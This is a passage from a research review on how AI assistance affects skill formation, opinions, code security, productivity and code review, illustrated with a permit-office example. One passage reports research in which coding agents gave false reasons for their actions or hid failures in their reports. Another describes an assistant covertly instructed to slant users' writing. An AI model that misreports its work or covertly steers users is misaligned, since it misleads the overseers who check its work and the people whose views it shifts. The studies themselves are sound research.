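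Fifteen minutes with a chatbot can't make an adult forget how to subtract fractions, so this isn't deskilling in the ordinary sense. The people without AI had just practised, and had seen the correct solution whenever they made a mistake. Liu and colleagues also suggest that getting answers in seconds changes people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes unaided work feel harder. They tested everyone immediately afterwards, so the effect might last for months or only a few hours.

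Researchers have found similar results outside online studies of this kind. Liu and colleagues cite a trial in which high-school students did worse on their own after practising mathematics with GPT-4. A trial by Anthropic found that developers who used AI to learn a programming library scored lower on a quiz about it.

### Practice with AI that made people better

Lira and colleagues found the opposite with cover letters. In an experiment with 2,238 people, they taught everyone five principles of clear professional writing. One group then practised by rewriting a poor cover letter with an AI tool that applied those principles, another rewrote it alone, and a third didn't practise. Everyone then rewrote a different letter without AI.

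The people who had practised with AI typed about a quarter as much as those who had practised alone, but they wrote better letters afterwards ($d = 0.38$). The advantage was just as large the next day ($d = 0.41$). By then, people who had practised alone did no better than people who hadn't practised at all. Yet when the researchers described the experiment to 150 other people, 65 per cent predicted that practising alone would teach more than practising with AI.

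The practical benefit was modest. When independent raters chose which of two applicants to interview, they picked the AI-trained writers 54 per cent of the time and those who had practised alone 50 per cent. A second experiment compared the AI tool with personal feedback from professional editors, who averaged 25 years of experience. The AI group's unaided letters followed the five principles slightly more closely than the editor group's ($d = 0.20$), but the raters were equally willing to interview both groups.

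Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found a benefit from AI when the task was closer to learning a subject. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. All of the students could use the usual sources, and some could also use ChatGPT.

Students who had been allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points (0.27 standard deviations) higher on a test that everyone took without it straight afterwards. The test had only five questions, so this is about a third of a question. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead, and the essays they wrote without AI were clearer and more relevant. Some students broke the rules during the first test, more often in the AI group, but Contractor and Reyes estimate that this explains at most a modest share of the gain.

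*The calculator analogy* describes four meta-analyses from 2025 that generally found better achievement among students who used AI tools, though one of them found smaller and more fragile effects on autonomy and agency.

### Why do the experiments disagree?

| Study | What the AI supplied | What people did without it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lira and colleagues | An improved version of a letter | Rewrote another letter | Better |
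| Contractor and Reyes | Explanations, drafts and summaries | Took tests and wrote an essay | Better |
| Melumad and Yun | A summary of a topic | Wrote advice | Worse |
| Liu and colleagues | Answers to problems | Solved more problems | Worse |

Part of the answer is probably that some AI output is a good example to learn from. In a further experiment by Lira and colleagues, people who only looked at a letter the AI had revised, without practising any more themselves, improved as much as people who had practised with the tool. A reader can see most of what makes a finished letter good and copy its structure next time, whereas the answer to a fraction problem shows much less about how to reach it.

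The comparison groups also differed. The people who practised writing letters on their own never saw a better version of what they had written. Liu and colleagues' participants without AI had to attempt each problem and then saw the solution if they got it wrong. AI may therefore teach more than practice without feedback but less than practice with feedback. The experiment with professional editors doesn't fully fit this explanation, although the AI's advantage there was small and didn't show up in the raters' interview choices.

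Less effort doesn't always mean less learning, as the cover letters show, but the kind of effort the tool removes seems to matter. Contractor and Reyes found that students with AI spent 12 per cent less time writing and 10 per cent more time reading and searching. Those who mostly asked for explanations kept their gains in test scores a week later, while those who had the AI write for them lost the improvement in their essays once they no longer had access to it. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) found in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* that people improved more on logic puzzles when they did more of the reasoning themselves while AI was available. These patterns all depend partly on what people chose to do, and keener students may ask for explanations more often.

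Motivation during the test could explain some of the rest. Contractor and Reyes paid students according to their performance, and Lira and colleagues offered an incentive for doing well the next day. Neither Melumad and Yun nor Liu and colleagues tied pay to quality, so their participants had little to lose by doing the minimum. Their results are still relevant, because an official with a backlog may also be tempted to do the minimum.

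For the permit office, the most important difference may be in the tasks people were given. Lira and colleagues gave participants a letter to rewrite, so much of the content was already there. A recruit could learn from the adviser's drafts how to set out a refusal clearly without learning when to refuse. The students in Contractor and Reyes's experiment had to understand something new, so it is better evidence that AI can help people think. But it tested what they had learned about a topic in one sitting, which gives little idea of how they would judge a case after years of starting from a draft.

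### Slanted suggestions change what people write and believe

A tool can also change someone's opinions without making them less able to write or reason. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help. The others had an assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers had secretly instructed it to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

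People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as unassisted writers to argue that it is good, and those with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Both shifts were about half a standard deviation. Some people accepted suggestions to save time, and the effect was larger among those who finished quickly. But participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences entirely by themselves, and the shift also appeared among people who spent four to six minutes on five sentences.

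The assistant also affected what people said they believed in a survey after writing. Of those who had written alone, 35 per cent said that social media is good for society, compared with 45 per cent of those who had used the favourable assistant. The change in belief, about 0.2 standard deviations in each direction, was smaller than the change in writing, so people probably wrote some things they didn't fully believe.

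Few people noticed the assistant's bias or its influence on them. Even among those whose view it opposed, only 30 per cent said its suggestions were unbalanced, and about 20 per cent thought it had influenced their argument.

Jakesch and colleagues consider several explanations. One is that the assistant supplied arguments people hadn't thought of, but then its influence should have grown as they wrote, and it was present from the first sentence. Another comes from self-perception theory, which holds that people without firm views work out what they think partly from what they do. Someone who has just written three sentences praising social media may conclude that she likes it.

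Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) followed this up with two preregistered experiments on 2,582 people. Their paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most participants were unaware of its bias. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. One might expect people to have firmer views on these than on social media. This is not an independent replication, because four of the researchers had also worked on the 2023 study.

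The follow-up also compared the suggestions with ready-made arguments for the same position. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions had the stronger effect, which fits the idea that taking part in the writing matters. But Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that attitudes moved by about half a point on a five-point scale even when people did not accept the suggested text.

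AI text can also influence the opinions of people who only read it. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), people saw search results on four public issues, and some also saw an AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms. Those who saw a summary had attitudes and policy support closer to its position than those who saw none.

### Do warnings help?

Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others afterwards. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that "nothing helped". *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found a similar result when people discussed personal problems with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. The labels changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them.

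A warning may fail because it doesn't tell people which of their thoughts to correct. An official who knows that her adviser leans towards developers still can't easily tell whether she likes a particular building because it is good or because the adviser influenced her.

These experiments show that a slanted assistant can shift people's opinions, but they don't measure how much ordinary assistants do so. Jakesch and colleagues deliberately made their assistant strongly one-sided, and 86 per cent of its complete sentences supported the intended view. They also surveyed people soon after the writing task, so the change might not have lasted. But an official may draft hundreds of letters a year with the same adviser, and if every official in the region uses it, any slant would push them all in the same direction.

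This kind of influence would be hard to detect by planting errors in the adviser's recommendations. An official should catch a missing fire exit, but there is no agreed answer to whether an extra storey suits its street. The office could instead randomly assign officials to review the same files with or without the adviser, then compare their decisions. Asking officials whether the adviser had changed their minds would probably reveal very little.

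## Do programmers still learn when AI writes the code?

Researchers can test people on code more easily than on whether an extra storey suits its street. A program usually either does what its author wanted or doesn't, and researchers can ask programmers to explain a piece of code or find the fault in it. Like the official, programmers who use AI are also starting to approve work that a machine has drafted.

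Most of the research concerns failure to form skill rather than deskilling.

### Learning a new library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the Anthropic trial in which developers who used AI scored lower on a quiz. The researchers recruited 52 programmers to learn Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for the programming language Python. Trio lets a program do several jobs at once, such as counting seconds while it waits for data. None of the programmers had used Trio before. Anthropic describes them as mostly junior, though more than half had been coding for at least seven years.

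Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. The first was to write a timer that printed each passing second while other parts of the program ran, and the second was to write code that fetched records and handled missing ones. All participants had instructions and could search the web. Half, chosen at random, also had a chat assistant running GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the whole solution on request. Shen and Tamkin asked everyone to work as fast as they could and told them that a quiz would follow. The quiz had 14 questions worth a total of 27 points, and nobody could use AI for it.

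Anthropic reports that the people who had used AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, compared with 67 per cent for those who had not ($d = 0.738$, $p = 0.010$). The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. With only 26 people in each group, the size of the effect is uncertain, and a rough calculation puts it between 0.2 and 1.3 standard deviations.

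The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant. But four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it, so AI probably saved more than two minutes on average.

In an earlier pilot with 20 people, the AI group was significantly faster and the gap in quiz scores was more than twice as large as in the main study ($d = 1.7$). Several people without AI had got stuck on Python problems unrelated to Trio, so Shen and Tamkin added hints for the main study. In their first pilot, 35 per cent of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did so in the next pilot after stricter warnings. For the main study, the researchers changed recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings.

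### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 AI users into six groups.

| What people did with the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it fix or check their code again and again ("iterative AI debugging") | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked a question or two, then let it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
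| Only asked for code, and pasted it in | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Only asked about concepts, and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Got the code first, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

Only two people got the code first and then asked about it, and they may simply have been good programmers. Their results are weak evidence that programmers should work that way. Even in a group of four, one person who scores 40 points higher raises the average by 10.

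People also chose how to use the assistant. Someone who already understands roughly how Trio works can ask one question about a concept and carry on, while someone who is lost may keep asking the assistant to fix things. The people who kept asking for fixes took the longest and scored the lowest, as we would expect if they were struggling from the start. Anthropic says the analysis doesn't establish that these patterns of use caused the scores. To test that, researchers would have to randomly assign people to ask for code, explanations or both.

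Still, the recordings suggest that the amount of typing didn't matter. People who copied out the assistant's code by hand scored about the same as people who pasted it. This fits the cover-letter experiment by Lira and colleagues, in which people who practised with AI typed much less but learned more.

### Does the gap last?

Shen and Tamkin gave the quiz right after the tasks, so their result could reflect a difference that disappears by the next day. Participants also received a flat fee of $150 and had no need to know Trio afterwards. One AI user said the time limit left less time than usual to understand the library. A programmer who expected to use Trio for the next year might have asked more questions or gone back to the documentation later.

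Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, added a delayed test. They gave computer science students three short programming tasks in C, with either ChatGPT or a web search without AI, and analysed the results of 55 students.

| | ChatGPT | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the programming tasks | 89% | 69% |
| Recall quiz, straight afterwards | 41% | 53% |
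| Same quiz, 48 hours later | 39% | 52% |

The gap in recall was about as large after two days as at the start, so the ChatGPT users had learned less but did not forget faster. They had also spent less time on the tasks, about 16 minutes compared with 24, which may explain part of the difference.

The quiz covered both general programming concepts and details of the students' own solutions. In one question, they had to recall a line of code they had submitted. People naturally remember less of something they didn't write, as with the essays in the study by Kosmyna and colleagues. The study is therefore better evidence of poorer memory for these tasks than of a decline in programming skill.

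Tests on new problems are more informative about skill. *AI Cosmos* (2026) tested 54 people who had practised with an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot acting as a teacher, or the researchers' own guided system, which included a place to write, run and correct code. A week after practising, everyone attempted two problems they had not seen before. The paper reports that people who had used the guided system improved most, whether they had started with high or low scores. This suggests that the design of the tool matters, but each group had fewer than 20 people, and no group practised without AI.

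### What earlier classroom studies found

The first controlled experiment on beginners, *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (Kazemitabaar, Chow and colleagues, 2023), had reassuring results. Over three weeks, it taught Python to 69 children aged 10 to 17 who had never written text-based code. About half were allowed to use Codex, an early OpenAI model that generated code from their plain-English descriptions.

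While they had Codex, those children scored 1.8 times as high as the comparison group for writing code. A week after the course, working without Codex, they did slightly better than the comparison group, though the difference could have been due to chance. This result may differ from Shen and Tamkin's because the course made it hard to hand over all the work. After each of the 45 tasks that allowed Codex, the children had to change a piece of code by hand. Instructors also marked their work and gave feedback. The children may therefore have had nearly as much useful practice as the comparison group, although the experiment didn't test this explanation.

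Children who had scored higher on a test before the Python course gained more from access to Codex. Later research, such as *The Widening Gap* (2024), looked for harms as well as benefits among beginners. Bergh and Vassar, reviewing studies of programming students, write that stronger students tend to question what the AI produces and work it into their own reasoning, while struggling students are more likely to accept it and come to depend on it. If so, a class can do as well as before on average while its weakest students learn less.

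*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) reports a longer study in which 32 undergraduates spent ten weeks learning React, a tool for building web pages. Students who relied more on AI acquired less skill. This was a correlation, and it may partly reflect that students who found React difficult had more reason to ask AI for help.

### Do coding agents make it worse?

The assistant in Shen and Tamkin's experiment answered questions in a chat window. A coding agent can change a programmer's files directly and carry out a larger task from a short instruction. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more, so they think their result is probably a lower bound on how much people offload their thinking. Some participants reread the task and rewrote their questions several times before sending them. That effort may have taught the participants something, and an agent requires less of it.

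Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, came close to testing this guess. They had 54 computer science students build a web-based variation on tic-tac-toe with a larger board. Half the students, chosen at random, had an agent that edited their code and let them accept or reject each change. The others had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write the program themselves. Both tools used GPT-4.1.

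The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the game's requirements. The researchers then asked everyone about the code they had just submitted.

| Question about the student's own code | Agent | Restricted chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in it? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two versions is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this part for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this part changed? | 74% | 75% |

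Agent users did little better than guessing at picking out their own code from two versions, but that test partly measures whether they wrote the code themselves. The questions about purpose are better evidence that they understood less. However, they were just as good at predicting what a change would do, which is an important part of understanding a program. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the prediction questions may have been too easy, or that people can understand how a website behaves without understanding its code.

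In a final task, all the students had to add features to their game with only the restricted chatbot to help. The agent users did about as well as the others. Balepur and colleagues estimate that starting with better code raised the agent users' accuracy by about 18 percentage points, and that understanding the code less well lowered their accuracy by about 20. These estimates are less certain than the main comparison, because the researchers randomly assigned the tools but not how well each student understood the code.

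The way students used the agent fits Shen and Tamkin's reasoning. About four-fifths of their instructions just copied the task's requirements, which takes very little thought. Students who approved the agent's changes one file at a time understood their code better than those who let changes through automatically, but they had also known more about web programming beforehand. They still scored below the chatbot group's average.

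The experiment doesn't show that agents are worse than the assistant Shen and Tamkin used, which would write a complete solution. Testing that would require a third group using an ordinary chatbot. The experiment also tested how well people understood one program, and someone could understand that program badly but still learn skills that help with the next. GPT-4.1 is also older than the models in today's agents. A better agent might explain its work more clearly, or it might make fewer mistakes and give people less reason to read the code.

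### Years of practice, and learning at work

Becoming a good programmer usually takes years, much longer than any of these experiments lasted. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Yao could not see who used AI, so he looked for signs of it in users' practice records, such as solving more problems on the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections after a failure.

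After the release of ChatGPT, users whose practice showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly. An increase of one standard deviation in those signs went with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, roughly 6 per cent of the average gain. Yao found no significant link among people who had reached elite contests that ban AI. Among those who had started in the AI era, a larger shift towards AI-like practice went with somewhat better team scores, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance ($p = 0.055$).

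One explanation is that the qualifying rounds filter out people who use AI to avoid practice, leaving those who use it to support their practice. But a programmer who was getting better would also solve more problems at the first attempt, so the measure may partly reflect skill. The timing of the shift in practice also didn't closely match the release of either ChatGPT or the coding assistant GitHub Copilot.

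Yao also describes two studies that measured how people in other jobs worked without AI after using it. In a three-month experiment, patent lawyers wrote better drafts with AI. When they later worked without it, the senior lawyers who had used it did better than lawyers who never had. Junior lawyers gained nothing on average, but their work was more often either good or poor, which suggests that AI had helped some of them learn and hindered others. At a call centre, workers who had used an AI assistant still dealt with customers faster during its outages than they had before they got it. People can evidently learn from AI at work, but these findings may not carry over to programmers, because a call-centre worker may pick up a good reply just by reading it, while a programmer can use a block of code without knowing why it works.

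Most of the evidence from software companies comes from interviews. In those conducted for *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026), senior engineers said that AI had taken over the entry-level tasks from which juniors used to learn. One had started out doing what he called "the menial work of development". The paper points out that companies had never really protected this way of learning, and that juniors' progress had depended on their circumstances. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), a study of junior developers, reports that some teams now set deadlines on the assumption that everyone uses AI, so a junior who wants to work through a problem without it may not have time.

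Junior engineers also see advantages. Those interviewed for *From Junior to Senior* (2026) said that AI freed up time and made faults easier to find, because they could paste in a long error log. One had never worked as an engineer without AI and so had nothing to compare it with. Such a person can't tell an interviewer what they have failed to learn, so tests without AI would be more useful than further interviews.

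### Why debugging matters to a supervisor

A developer interviewed for *Beyond the Commit* (2026) remembered reading through "tons and tons of stack traces" before having Copilot. A stack trace lists the steps a program was carrying out when it failed. Reading them was tedious, but the developer said it taught skills that were useful later. Another interviewee thought some of these skills might fall out of use, as handwriting has.

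Shen and Tamkin designed their quiz to test the skills they thought people would still need when AI writes most of the code. They left out questions on writing code, partly because a programmer can easily look up forgotten syntax. They kept questions on concepts, reading code and debugging (finding out why a program fails and fixing it).

One common mistake with Trio shows how a supervisor would use these skills. Suppose a program has a function that saves a permit record and must wait for another computer to reply. In Python, calling such a function directly does nothing unless the programmer writes "await" in front of the call. Without it, the program may carry on without saving the record. A supervisor who reads code well could spot the omission before the town starts using the program, and one who can debug could trace a missing permit back to that line. Both need to know what "await"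 does. An AI assistant might well catch this mistake, but the faults left for the supervisor, including security gaps, would then likely be harder to find.

Shen and Tamkin found the largest gap between participants with and without AI on the debugging questions, and the smallest on reading code. They had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result. They suggest that people without AI learned to debug by making mistakes. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical AI user. Many of the extra errors involved "await" and other concepts that the quiz covered.

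If they are right, a tool that prevents mistakes also removes some of the practice people need to find them. The recruit in the permit office may misread fewer site plans with a good adviser, and so get less practice at finding mistakes in the adviser's recommendations.

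## Can programmers tell how well they work with AI, and can they check its code?

A programmer with little practice at finding faults can still work safely if she judges her own ability accurately and somebody has the time and skill to check the code. She can then take longer over it herself or ask someone else to check it. Researchers have found problems with both conditions.

### Less secure code, and more faith in it

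In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people, mostly students, five short programming tasks in which it was easy to leave a security hole. All of them could search the web, and 33 could also use an assistant built on Codex, the early OpenAI model also used in the children's Python course.

One task was to write a function that adds a student's name and age to a database. Pasting the name straight into a database command is the obvious way to do this, but it lets anyone type a command in place of a name and have the database run it. Of the people with AI, 36 per cent wrote code with this flaw, compared with 7 per cent (one person) of those without. The table shows how many people wrote secure code for the four tasks on which the AI group did worse. Results on the fifth task were mixed.

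| Task | Secure, with AI | Secure, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |

Yet on every task, the people with AI were on average more confident that their code was secure. Within the AI group, those who wrote insecure code trusted the assistant more than those who wrote secure code.

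The evidence on security is weaker than it looks in the table, because only 14 people worked without AI. When Perry and colleagues pooled the tasks and adjusted for experience, the gap narrowly missed statistical significance ($p = 0.056$).

Codex is also long out of date. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites a 2023 replication of earlier research that found the share of insecure suggestions had fallen from about 37 to 27 per cent, and an experiment in which people who used an assistant to write C produced only 10 per cent more security bugs. Current models probably make fewer of these mistakes, so the error rates from 2022 are a poor guide to today's tools. The overconfidence may last longer, because a better assistant gives people more reason to trust it and they still have to work out which of its answers to doubt.

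### Slower, but feeling faster

Speed is easier to measure than security. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided for each one whether the developer could use AI. They measured the effect as

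$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time without AI}} - 1$$

so a negative number means that AI saved time.

| | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The measured times came from the developers' own records of how long they spent on each task, and those records contradicted their overall impression.

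The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times, both with AI ($r = 0.64$) and without it ($r = 0.59$). But they were wrong about how much AI helped, perhaps because a developer does each task only once and never finds out how long it would have taken the other way. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the time feel shorter.

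Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, but spent some of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions.

Becker and colleagues warned against generalising from this result. The projects were large and old, averaging more than a million lines of code, and the developers knew them well enough that an assistant had little to add. The researchers thought AI might well speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code, and that better models could reverse the result even in the setting they studied.

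### Developers who would rather not work without AI

Their organisation, METR (2026), began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. It covered more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

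Both new intervals include zero, but METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up by more than these estimates, because many no longer wanted to work without it. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had kept back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably put people off too.

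Suppose AI halves the time a developer needs for five of her tasks and makes no difference to five others. If she submits only the second five, the experiment will show no benefit. METR calls its data very weak evidence for how large the speed-up has become, and is redesigning the study. The 2025 result is no longer a good reason to think AI slows programmers down, and developers who felt faster in early 2026 may have been right.

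A developer who refuses to work without AI isn't necessarily dependent on it. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber, but someone who prefers an Uber can usually still walk. Such refusals make dependence harder to detect, because researchers can't measure how well people work without AI if they won't work without it. The developers who rely on AI most are likely to be the ones missing from the data.

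Surveys don't solve this problem. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers to try to find out how much more value they created with AI, rather than how much faster they worked, because AI can change which tasks people take on. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard that she would never have made by hand. The distinction is sensible, but the answers still depend on people's impressions of their own work, which were badly wrong in the 2025 trial.

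### Twice the output and thinner review

Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague reads before it goes into the shared code. The colleague can catch what an overconfident author missed, if reviewers can keep up with the changes.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests as written by AI, up from almost none. It gave developers unlimited access to AI tools, so it was probably well ahead of most companies in using AI.

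| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| Reviewed with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

Some of the rise in output had causes other than AI. The main estimate by He and colleagues is that AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5, though they are less sure of the size of the effect than of its direction.

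The number of pull requests at the company tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month and approved most of the extra ones without comment. Reviewers probably didn't read everything as closely as before, though a silent approval can follow a careful reading that found no problems.

Quality didn't obviously suffer. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after one of their AI-written changes went in. These results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but a revert happens only after someone notices a fault, and both measures miss slow damage, such as code becoming harder to change. Bug fixes per developer also rose more than pull requests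 overall (2.6 times compared with 1.8), and He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra fixes were for old faults or for new ones in AI-written code.

The thinner review looks more like the result of overload across the whole company than of reviewers giving AI-written code less attention than other code. After the company set its target, AI-written pull requests were about as likely to get a human review as others by the same author in the same month. They also drew 9 per cent more human comments and took 20 per cent longer to get through review.

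Studies of open-source projects give mixed evidence on how thoroughly people review AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites one study in which many AI-generated pull requests got no review, and another, of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review for AI-written code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that in 332 active projects, people reviewed AI pull requests at rates 3 to 12 percentage points lower than others, but the gap was no longer consistent when the analysis weighted the data by contributor.

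*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) is more reassuring. In the typical project, almost no pull requests were merged without review, whether a person or an agent wrote them. Among projects that skipped some reviews, the rate of unreviewed pull requests from agents was 69 per cent for tests and 25 per cent for bug fixes, which suggests that people were focusing on riskier changes. That may be sensible, but a bad test can let many later faults through.

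### How experienced developers check an agent's work

Review counts don't show what a reviewer does with the code. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, most with at least seven years of programming experience, about supervising coding agents. The developers rarely watched an agent work. They mostly checked the result afterwards, using shortcuts they had developed.

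Several developers treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done. "I don't care what it does in between," one said. But an agent can depart from its plan, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave reasons for their actions that were not the real ones, or hid failures in their reports. Others took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed a summary of the changes.

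Developers also tended to trust the agent when they were working with something unfamiliar, which is when they were least able to catch its mistakes. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had read every line and said the lines "looked legit", but they didn't yet know Go well enough for reading the code to be much of a check.

The shortcuts save a lot of work. Developers found code they hadn't written slow to read, and one spent a long time working out how to change a font size. When they asked an agent to fix one fault, it sometimes changed other parts too, so they had to review everything again. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. The developers also divided work into small pieces that were easier to check, and were stricter with important software than with prototypes. One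 approved every line of serious work because colleagues made decisions that depended on that developer knowing exactly how the code behaved.

Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at the same company as the researchers, and interviews can't show how often a shortcut lets a fault through. But *Hedwig* (2026) found similar worries in a survey of 21 other experienced users, with 13 concerned about subtle bugs that pass review and 12 about losing their own understanding of the code.

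### How overconfidence feeds on itself

Suppose the town's programmer has to decide whether to read an AI-written change to the permit software. Let $p$ be the chance that it contains a serious fault, $q$ the chance that she would spot the fault, $L$ the hours that a missed fault would cost the town, and $c$ the hours that reading takes. Reading saves time on average if

$$p\,q\,L > c$$

Suppose one in ten AI-written changes has a serious fault, and a programmer who reads the changes would spot 80 per cent of those faults. Each one she misses adds ten hours of work. Reading a change then saves 0.8 hours on average and takes half an hour, so it is worth doing. But if she thinks only one change in fifty has a fault, she will expect reading to save about ten minutes, so she will skip it. She then won't find the faults that would have corrected her estimate. She may hear about them months later,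 or a colleague may fix them without telling her.

When a programmer overrates her understanding of the program, the effect is much the same. If she is sure she knows what the change does, she sees no reason to read it or to practise reading code like it.

Meanwhile she gets less practice. If her chance of spotting a fault falls to 30 per cent, reading the code saves only 0.3 hours on average, less time than the reading takes. Even if she now learned the true fault rate, skipping the check would be sensible that day. If she reads the code anyway and thinks she still spots faults as well as she used to, she will approve bad code with too much confidence.

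No study has followed programmers through this whole process. Separate studies cover parts of it, such as the misplaced confidence in the experiment by Perry and colleagues and the weaker debugging of people who had used AI to learn Trio. Becker and colleagues found that programmers misjudged their speed, but a programmer can do that and still understand her code well. Programmers also get feedback that the permit official doesn't, because a bad enough fault crashes the program. Some experienced users in the *Hedwig* survey already suspected that they were coming to understand their code less well, which gives them a reason to check it.

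### Can tests and AI reviewers do the reading instead?

One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues thought people might eventually stop reading code altogether. They would take full responsibility for the tests, make sure these captured what the program should do, and let an AI system rewrite the code until it passed. This is a serious proposal, because a computer can run thousands of tests after every change, while a tired person reading hundreds of lines will miss things.

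Tests check only what somebody thought to test. In the experiment by Perry and colleagues, one participant handed in the assistant's code for signing messages after it passed a test, but the code was insecure. Another participant's tests didn't reveal that the program had set aside too little memory for its answer. A test that adds "Maria, 19" to the student database and then finds her there will pass even if a stranger can type a command in place of a name, and someone has to know about that attack to write a test for it.

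Asking an AI system to write the tests helps only partly. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) asked four coding agents, including ones running GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to build checks for whether a program met a written specification. None of the agents built faithful checks for more than 63 per cent of the 291 tasks, although they could see a correct version of the program. Some checks raised false alarms because they were stricter than the specification. Most of the violations that the checks missed still got through when the researchers supplied situations known to expose them, so the problem was mainly in the checks themselves. Later models may do better, but for now a person who relies on an agent's tests needs to be able to judge them.

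AI reviewers can catch faults that nobody wrote a test for. The best evidence for relying on them may come from the company that He and colleagues studied, where AI review spread to most pull requests without an obvious rise in reverts. But people still reviewed two-thirds of the pull requests there, so the company didn't test AI review alone. He and colleagues also note that researchers are only beginning to evaluate such tools. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) associates review by GitHub's Copilot with slightly faster merging of human-written pull requests, but the speed of merging doesn't show how many faults Copilot found.

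An AI reviewer may also share the blind spots of the AI system that wrote the code. One developer in the interviews felt safer when two agents gave similar answers to the same prompt. Agreement is some evidence that an answer is right if the agents make different mistakes, but much weaker evidence if they learned the same bad habit from the same examples.

Neither tests nor AI reviewers can settle whether the specification was right. If the council asks for software that rejects any application with a missing form, the code can pass every test and review while turning away people whose forms the town lost. A programmer who reads the code might notice that it gives clerks no way to correct the error.

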